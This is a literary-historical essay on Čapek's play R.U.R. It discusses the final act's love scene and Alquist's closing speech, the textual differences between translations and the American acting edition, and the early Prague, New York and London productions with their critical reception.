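Primus tells Robot Helena she is beautiful. She goes to the mirror where Alquist saw the last human face and asks what being beautiful is for. Then she sees Primus reflected behind her, notices that his head and shoulders differ from hers, and combs his hair over his forehead. He asks whether her heart ever beats as though something had to happen at once. She looks at his hair and bursts out laughing.

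The laughter wakes Alquist, who thinks people have come back. Wyllie's translation leaves the word "laughter" out of Alquist's line, although it explains his mistake. Ten years before the revolt, Hallemeier had said nobody had ever seen a Robot smile.

### Alquist's test

Alquist asks whether the two are engaged. (Wyllie translates this as "in love", but the Czech *snoubenci* means a betrothed couple.) They tell him they are Robots. Robot Helena turns away in embarrassment, and when Alquist takes her by the shoulder, Primus tells him to leave her alone. Alquist notices that Primus is protecting her. He sends her out and learns that Gall made both of them two years earlier.

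Alquist tells Primus that he must experiment on Gall's Robots, and orders him to take Robot Helena to the dissecting room. Primus picks up a heavy pestle and threatens to smash Alquist's head in. Alquist tells him to do it, and asks what will become of the Robots afterwards. Primus falls to his knees, bares his chest and offers himself instead, since he was made from the same material on the same day as she was. When Alquist asks whether he doesn't want to live, Primus says not without her. Alquist warns him in Damon's words that "it's better to live", but Primus does not take back his offer.

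Alquist then calls Robot Helena in and asks her to help him dissect Primus. She screams and begins to cry. He tells her that she will forget Primus within a week and should be glad to be alive. She quietly offers to go in Primus's place, but Primus bars her way. She threatens to jump out of the window if he goes. He holds on to her and tells Alquist that he will kill neither of them. When Alquist asks why not, Primus answers that they belong to each other.

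Primus and Robot Helena care very much what happens to each other, and each tries to stop the other from going. Their willingness to die would not have shown much by itself, because Sulla was also willing and didn't care what happened to her. Their concern for each other is new among the Robots, who in Hallemeier's account did not even love themselves. Alquist opens the door and whispers that they may go wherever they like. He calls them Adam and Eve and tells them to be husband and wife.

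### The closing speech and the American ending

Left alone, Alquist tiptoes to the bench, pours out the test tubes and throws the scientific books on the floor. He opens a Bible and reads from the first chapter of Genesis, in which God makes man and woman on the sixth day, tells them to multiply, and gives them dominion over every living thing. Domin had promised to make man the lord of creation, but Alquist now applies that grant of power to two Robots, Primus and Helena.

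Alquist kneels and uses the prayer of Simeon, the old man in Luke's Gospel who can die in peace once he has seen the infant Jesus. He asks Rossum, Fabry and Gall what they ever invented to compare with the couple who invented love. He says that life will start again from love, "naked and small", and take root in a wasteland. Houses, machines and famous names will fall. He repeats that life will not perish, and the curtain comes down as he stretches out his hands.

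The American acting edition of the Selver-Playfair version has a shorter and milder last act.

| | Unabridged text | American acting edition |
|---|---|---|
| Voice of the Robots' government | Damon | Radius |
| Output | more than they can store | a billion tons of coal in one year, nine million spindles, no room left |
| Dissection | Alquist cuts Damon, who staggers out | Radius goes in, but Alquist cannot cut him |
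| Maker of the lovers | Gall | no name given |
| Alquist's last words | "Will not perish!" | "Adam—Eve." |

Another American edition, credited to Selver alone, adds "The world is yours" and sends the couple off arm in arm. In the library journal *ICarbS, Volume 4, Issue 2* (1981), Mary Anne Fox argued that these cuts had kept the play's religious ending from English-speaking audiences and readers for more than fifty years. Her claim is too sweeping, because Blackbird's *Variant Editions of R.U.R. in Translation* (2022) shows that the Oxford edition of Selver and Playfair includes Alquist's speech. Blackbird could find only a 1966 printing, so it is not clear when Oxford began to print the speech.

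Fox found evidence that Čapek knew about the cuts to the ending and minded them. In a short note to a correspondent she could not identify, he supplied lines from the speech for "Mr. E. Marsh" and described the ending as "suppressed". Marsh was very likely Edward Marsh, a British civil servant and keen theatregoer. Čapek left out several sentences of the speech, and Fox thinks he was writing from memory. She also infers that nobody had consulted him about the cuts.

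After the Theatre Guild staged the play in New York in 1922, John Corbin, the drama critic of *The New York Times*, called the ending "vague and flabby" and suspected the adapters were to blame. Theresa Helburn, the Guild's director, replied that two Czechoslovaks had checked the English translation word for word against the original. She wrote that the Guild had then trimmed the ending's sentiment in rehearsal, along with some of the "bloody horror" of the dissection. She thought Czech audiences accepted "a more primitive emotional appeal" than American ones.

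But Corbin also described a scene, found in neither the Czech nor the published English text, in which a radiant mother comes out of a woodcutter's hut with a newborn baby as a sign that life goes on. If he reported it accurately, the Guild was adding sentiment as well as cutting it, and Fox has reason to call Helburn's reply "perhaps disingenuous". Selver may not deserve Fox's blame. Robert Philmus, quoted on the American Modernism blog in 2013, argued that neither edition credited to Selver preserves his original work, and called the result "translation by committee".

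### Who or what survives

According to the synopsis in the Selver-Playfair version, "mankind is about to start afresh." Fox similarly reads the play as a statement of faith that man can survive a catastrophe of his own making if he passes on joy, spiritual growth and love. Corbin, who had seen the shortened ending, took the transfer of life to the Robots as a nihilistic revolt against civilisation. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, is more guarded and finds "hope of a sort".

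Wyllie's translation makes the hopeful reading look stronger than it is. In it, Alquist says that our cities, factories, art and philosophies "will not pass away". In the Czech, he says that they will be of no use to the new life, which will survive anyway, and adds *jen my jsme zahynuli* ("only we have perished"). He promises six times in the speech that life (*život*) will not perish, but never says this of mankind. He knows that the human species is finished. Fox is right only if being human means loving, weeping and laughing, whatever one's ancestry. The play supports this too, since Alquist takes the pair for people and calls them Adam and Eve, though they inherit our capacity for love without our art or ideas.

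Even this depends on their having children, and the dialogue suggests they can't. Domin explains in the prologue that artificial people have little need for sexual organs, and the committee confirms that Robots cannot breed. *Issues in Science and Technology*, reviewing a newer translation by Štěpán Šimek, calls them only "superficially male and female". Gall says in Act One that Robot Helena will never be a lover or a mother.

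Alquist clearly expects Primus and Robot Helena to have children. He reads out the command to "be fruitful, and multiply", and the life he describes, which begins naked and small, sounds like a baby. But he has been wrong before, and he is a builder who has examined neither of them. He has also just poured his experiments on the floor. If he is wrong, he has thrown away whatever slim chance the other Robots had, and they will all be dead in twenty years.

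Human births stopped earlier in the play without explanation, which prepares the audience for the idea that robot births could begin the same way. Alquist calls this the day of grace, so any children Primus and Helena had would be a miracle. Čapek left open whether they would have children, but the New York production put a baby on stage.

A Czech study on kniznice.cz gives a more ordinary explanation for the love between Primus and Robot Helena, tracing it to Gall, who remade Robots into people out of love for Helena Glory. In its reading, a human soul awakens in two of these new Robots, with a sense of beauty and a readiness for sacrifice. This fits the play, in which Gall made both of them and no ordinary Robot falls in love. The American acting edition omits Alquist's questions about who made them, so its readers would more easily have taken the love for a miracle.

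But Gall's work can't be the whole cause. He altered a few hundred Robots, and the others whom Čapek shows, Radius and Damon, wanted to rule. Robot Helena came from the same workshop and spent Act One in a daze, but something has woken her since. It may have been horror and pain, which the committee claims gave the Robots souls, and she does turn faint at Damon's screams shortly before the love scene. Most likely Gall made such feelings possible without knowing how to produce them. Alquist gives him no credit, naming him among the great inventors only to say that two Robots have outdone them.

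## The 1921 premiere, the early productions and Čapek's own account

Čapek expected the National Theatre in Prague to stage *R.U.R.* by the end of 1920. According to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that is why the publisher Aventinum brought the book out in November, with a woodcut cover by Čapek's brother Josef. The printer's note, which Blackbird reproduces, puts the first edition at 2,000 copies. In the Czech subtitle, Čapek calls the work a "collective drama".

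### Two premieres

The National Theatre in Prague postponed its opening of *R.U.R.* to 25 January 1921. An amateur company in Hradec Králové, a town east of Prague, had planned to stage the play after the Prague opening but kept its original date, so it gave the first performance on 2 January. A State Railways inspector directed the production. The Ministry blames the amateurs for not respecting the postponement. According to another account, nobody told them about it, which is more plausible because they had intended to perform second.

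Either date can reasonably be considered the premiere. An audience first saw the play on 2 January, and its first professional production, which Čapek had intended as the opening, followed in Prague on 25 January. A centenary report by the Czech news agency ČTK, *Sté výročí Čapkových robotů*, and the Czech study *Čapkova hra o Robotech* (2020) both call the Prague performance the "official" premiere.

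Vojta Novák directed the Prague production. The architect Bedřich Feuerstein designed the sets and Josef Čapek designed the costumes. It ran for 63 performances, according to Marcia Jessen's website on Basil Rathbone, the English actor who later played Domin in London.

Čapek's stage directions describe the Robots differently in the prologue and the later acts. In the prologue they dress like people, with abrupt movements and speech, blank faces and a fixed stare. In the later acts they wear belted linen blouses with a brass number on the chest. The audience can therefore mistake Sulla for a human, as Helena does, but after the prologue it can always tell who is a Robot.

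Čapek uses the adjective *úseční* for the robots' movements. Štěpán Šimek's recent translation renders it as "choppy". Jonathan Bolton, a Harvard professor of Slavic literature, writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks this makes the robots too obviously mechanical, since the word can also mean brusque or precise. Bolton cites the scholar Jana Horáková, who observes that the first robots theatre audiences saw were people pretending to be robots. The actors' stiff movements may have done as much as anything in the text to persuade the public that a robot is a machine.

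Čapek revised the play within months. The thesis *Vizuální interpretace díla Karla Čapka R.U.R* lists a second edition in spring 1921 and a third that autumn. English translators worked from different Czech texts, so some differences between their translations come from the Czech originals.

### How the English text came about

Paul Selver had translated the play by 1921, probably without a commission, and sold his version to the St Martin's Theatre in London. Nigel Playfair adapted it for the stage in 1922. He cut about sixty lines, added a few, and gave the Robot Damon's part to Radius. Before the play opened in London, the Theatre Guild, a New York company, bought the American rights and made further changes in rehearsal. The London production adopted several of the Guild's changes and cut two characters, the R.U.R. directors Fabry and Hallemeier.

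From the late 1980s, critics accused Selver of betraying Čapek. Robert Philmus defended him in *Matters of Translation*, an article summarised in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (2001). Philmus pointed out that Selver's version of a later Čapek play, *Bílá nemoc*, is as competent as most translations of the time. Selver also worked from either the 1920 edition or a manuscript, so it is unfair to accuse him of departing from the revised 1921 text. Philmus drew mainly on a typescript in the British Library. The St Martin's Theatre had sent it to the Lord Chamberlain's Office, the British theatre censor, two weeks before the London opening.

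Nobody has found Selver's original translation, so it is unclear how much of the damage he caused. Playfair, the Guild and the London company all altered the script after him, so he is unlikely to have caused all of it. He later wrote a satirical novel, *One, Two, Three* (1926), about his experience of getting *R.U.R.* staged.

### New York and London

The Theatre Guild opened *R.U.R.* at the Garrick Theatre on 9 October 1922 and gave 184 performances. Philip Moeller directed and Lee Simonson designed it. Spencer Tracy and Pat O'Brien, who both became film stars, made their Broadway debuts as Robots.

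The Theatre Guild's *Producer's Note* (1923) prints extracts from the New York reviews. Alexander Woollcott of the *Herald* called the play "murderous social satire" in the form of hair-raising melodrama, and the critic of *The Call*, a socialist daily, praised it as an attack on industrial society. The extracts are the producer's own selection, which quotes John Corbin of *The New York Times* commending "the intelligence of its writing" but omits his complaint that the ending was "vague and flabby".

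American reviews were mixed, according to Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022), and some papers mistook Čapek for a Hungarian or a Russian. One review it reprints, *Russians at Large*, attributes the play's gloom to the Russian character and adds that Russian playwrights "are normal only when crazy".

In a sympathetic review published within a week of the American opening, *In the New York Theaters*, Broun (1922) called the play "an intellectual melodrama" in which sociological discussion provides relief between the thrills. He also described a Robot as "a mechanical man", just before explaining that old Rossum had discovered how to create life. Six years later, a metal robot named Eric appeared before the British public with the letters R.U.R. across its chest. By the time Čapek protested, in *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, there were steel robots that told the time and flew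 aeroplanes, and he admitted that he could no longer change anything.

Basil Dean's London production opened at the St Martin's Theatre on 24 April 1923 and ran until 11 August, for 126 or 127 performances. Within days, *R.U.R. v Londýně* (Stránský, 1923) reported its success in the Czech newspaper *Lidové noviny* and described the London critics' comparisons with H. G. Wells. Reviewers singled out the factory sirens and Leslie Banks's performance as Radius.

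The censor objected, among other things, to Alquist quoting the Bible in his closing speech, which may explain why so much of the speech disappeared. Some of it seems to have survived in London, where audiences probably heard an ending that New Yorkers did not. *The Graphic* wrote on 5 May that Brember Wills, as Alquist, "rings the curtain impressively down on the Book of Genesis." The London programme also divides the play into four acts and has no Fabry, like the Oxford edition, which includes a version of the speech.

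The most detailed criticism came from a reviewer who signed as "Tarn" in The Spectator (*"R.U.R." at St. Martin's*, 1923). Tarn found the play gripping as melodrama but disappointing as a play of ideas, with types in place of characters. Tarn considered Helena the worst of them, "two or three centuries behind the life of the factory", and complained that she was always on stage. Tarn also thought the plot depended on an absurdity, since a firm that makes Robots by the hundred thousand would have at least a hundred printed copies of the formula, and compared it to a tragedy in which Mr. Ford loses the formula for his motors.

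That objection is hard to answer. The ingredients that only Gall could prepare make the secret a little more plausible, but they don't explain why a company with so much to lose kept only two copies. Tarn complains that Helena is told nothing about the revolution, but the play presents this as the directors' failing, since their secrecy leads her to burn the manuscript.

### Later translations and the 2024 volume

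English readers had no complete text for more than sixty years, until Claudia Novack-Jones translated the revised version of 1921, with Damon restored, in 1989. Peter Majer and Cathy Porter published a translation in 1999, and David Wyllie released a free one online in 2006. Šimek translated the first edition of 1920 for *R.U.R. and the Vision of Artificial Life* (2024), an MIT Press volume edited by the Czech chemical engineer Jitka Čejková.

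The volume prints twenty essays after the play, mostly by scientists, many of whom study artificial life and ask whether it can be created in a laboratory. They saw old Rossum's second chemistry of life as anticipating their question, and Čejková compares his creatures with her "liquid robots", droplets of decanol that can navigate a maze. Bolton admires the essays but finds it strange that none of them discusses the hubris of making life, which he considers one of the play's main themes. He also notes that only one mentions Damon.

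### The debate at the St Martin's

During the London run, the management invited the playwright George Bernard Shaw, the essayist and novelist G. K. Chesterton, and Commander Kenworthy, a Member of Parliament, to debate the play's meaning. The discussion took place on Thursday 21 June 1923. Dennis Jerz's guide to the play at Seton Hill University dates it to 1924, but this must be wrong, since The Spectator (1923) reported the discussion in its issue of 30 June 1923.

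Chesterton assumed the play was about industry and capitalism. He talked about capitalism's "headlong yet casual" rise and described Richard Cobden and John Bright, the Victorian champions of free trade, as reckless romantics who had committed their country to something they did not understand. He said the process could end with a "super-Robot" who made exactly what he liked and starved everyone else, until the people rose up and removed him. Kenworthy found lessons about the madness of war and the need for internationalism, and pointed to the directors' attempt to break up the Robots' unity. The magazine did not report Shaw's argument.

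Čapek replied in July in the *Saturday Review*, a London weekly. The speakers had concentrated on the Robots, but he confessed that as the author he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

Čapek said he had wanted to write two comedies in one. The first was a comedy of science, in which the younger Rossum takes his uncle's old dream of making a man and turns it into mass production. The industry then has to keep going, faster and faster, and the people who think they control it find that it controls them. The MIT Press Reader quotes him as saying that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands."

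Čapek described the play as partly a comedy of truth. Domin argues that technical progress frees people from hard labour, while Alquist believes that it demoralises them. Busman holds that only industry can supply what modern people need, and Helena fears the whole inhuman machinery. Čapek thought that all four idealists were right, and so were the Robots who revolt against them. He also saw the social conflicts of his own day as struggles between truths and ideals of equal worth, although people usually describe them as truth against selfish error. He added, a little ruefully, that none of the distinguished speakers had noticed this.

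### How far the play supports him

Čapek had read both Domin's argument and Alquist's in one book shortly before *R.U.R.* came out. In May 1920 he reviewed Jindřich Fleischner's *Chrám práce* ("The Cathedral of Work"), which praises creative labour as part of what makes us human. In Čapek's summary, quoted by Bolton, Fleischner also argues that machines are "slaves of iron" and have made human slaves unnecessary. So Čapek probably did not invent the comedy of truth just to defend the play in London.

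The play's structure also shows Čapek's interest in people. Radius is the only Robot with much to say before the massacre, and Act Two is mostly people in a besieged room arguing about what they have done. Robots dominate only the last act, and by then they too feel horror, grief or love.

Čapek's claim that everybody is right is harder to accept, because it fits his characters' beliefs much better than their actions. Domin is sincere when he talks about ending the slavery of work, and Alquist turns out to be right about what happens to people who have nothing to do. Radius has a case too. The directors justified their treatment of Robots by saying that Robots want nothing, which is no longer true once Gall has made Robots who do. But Domin also plans to manufacture Robots who will hate one another all their lives, and the Robots order the killing of every man and woman on earth.

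His London critics had an excuse for missing the balance, because the Selver-Playfair text had cut most of Busman's case.

Chesterton's reading was closer to Čapek's than the reply might suggest. An industry that its owners can't control is close to what Chesterton meant by "headlong and casual", and Alquist says outright that mankind will die of the shareholders' dividends. Chesterton's "super-Robot" fits less well with the play, where bread costs almost nothing and people decline amid plenty. *The Tatler* went further and took the Robots to be the workers, whom their employers had unwisely educated. Radius in Helena's library fits this reading well enough, but the story also includes human workers, who smash the Robots that have taken their jobs.

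Others have read the play as a satire of communism. Kinyon's *The Phenomenology of Robots* (1999) compares Radius, who claims to speak for all Robots and wants power for himself, with Čapek's view of communist leaders. In *Why Am I Not a Communist?* (1924), Čapek wrote that communism's great slogan was *moc* ("power"), not *pomoc* ("help"). Both sides can find support in the play, which is good evidence for his claim that he had not written it for either.

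Many reviewers compared the play to *Frankenstein*. *The Era* wrote of "our old friend Frankenstein and the monster", and Corbin's review in New York was headlined "A Czecho-Slovak Frankenstein". The comparison suits old Rossum, but he is dead before the play begins, and his monsters lived for days at most. The danger comes from his nephew's factory, as Čapek said. Gall complicates this account because he alters the Robots secretly and on his own, and Tarn noticed that he carries on the older Rossum's tradition. Čapek's description of an industry out of control leaves out how much depends on Gall's experiment.

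Isaac Asimov, the American science-fiction writer, thought *R.U.R.* "a terribly bad" play that was immortal for one word. He wrote this in 1979, when most English readers still knew only the shortened text, though a fuller one would not have fixed the thin characters that Tarn disliked. The critic John Clute admired the play's "exorbitant wit and almost demonic energy". Čapek himself may have agreed more with Asimov. *Newsweek*'s obituary, which Jerz quotes, reported that he considered the play the least interesting of all his works.

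Čapek was also accused of despair. In 1927 the Czech critic A. M. Píša counted his work among the utopian writing of the time most notable for its pessimism about civilisation. The play's last scene is hopeful, but many found it weaker than what came before, and *The Illustrated London News* wrote that it dropped "almost to bathos". Čapek had doubts about it too. In a letter that Kinyon quotes, he told Olga Scheinpflugová, the actress he later married, that he had been unwell and had searched for a resolution "in agreement and love" almost *křečovitě*, "convulsively". The word comes from *křeč*, "cramp", which is also the word used for Robot cramp in the play.

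Kinyon thinks the ending is darker than Čapek realised, because Alquist blesses the new couple with a command to rule over other creatures, and the wish to rule had ruined both people and Robots. This reading may be too harsh, since the command comes from a passage in Genesis about fish and birds. But critics who found the massacre more convincing than the reconciliation were close to Čapek's own opinion.
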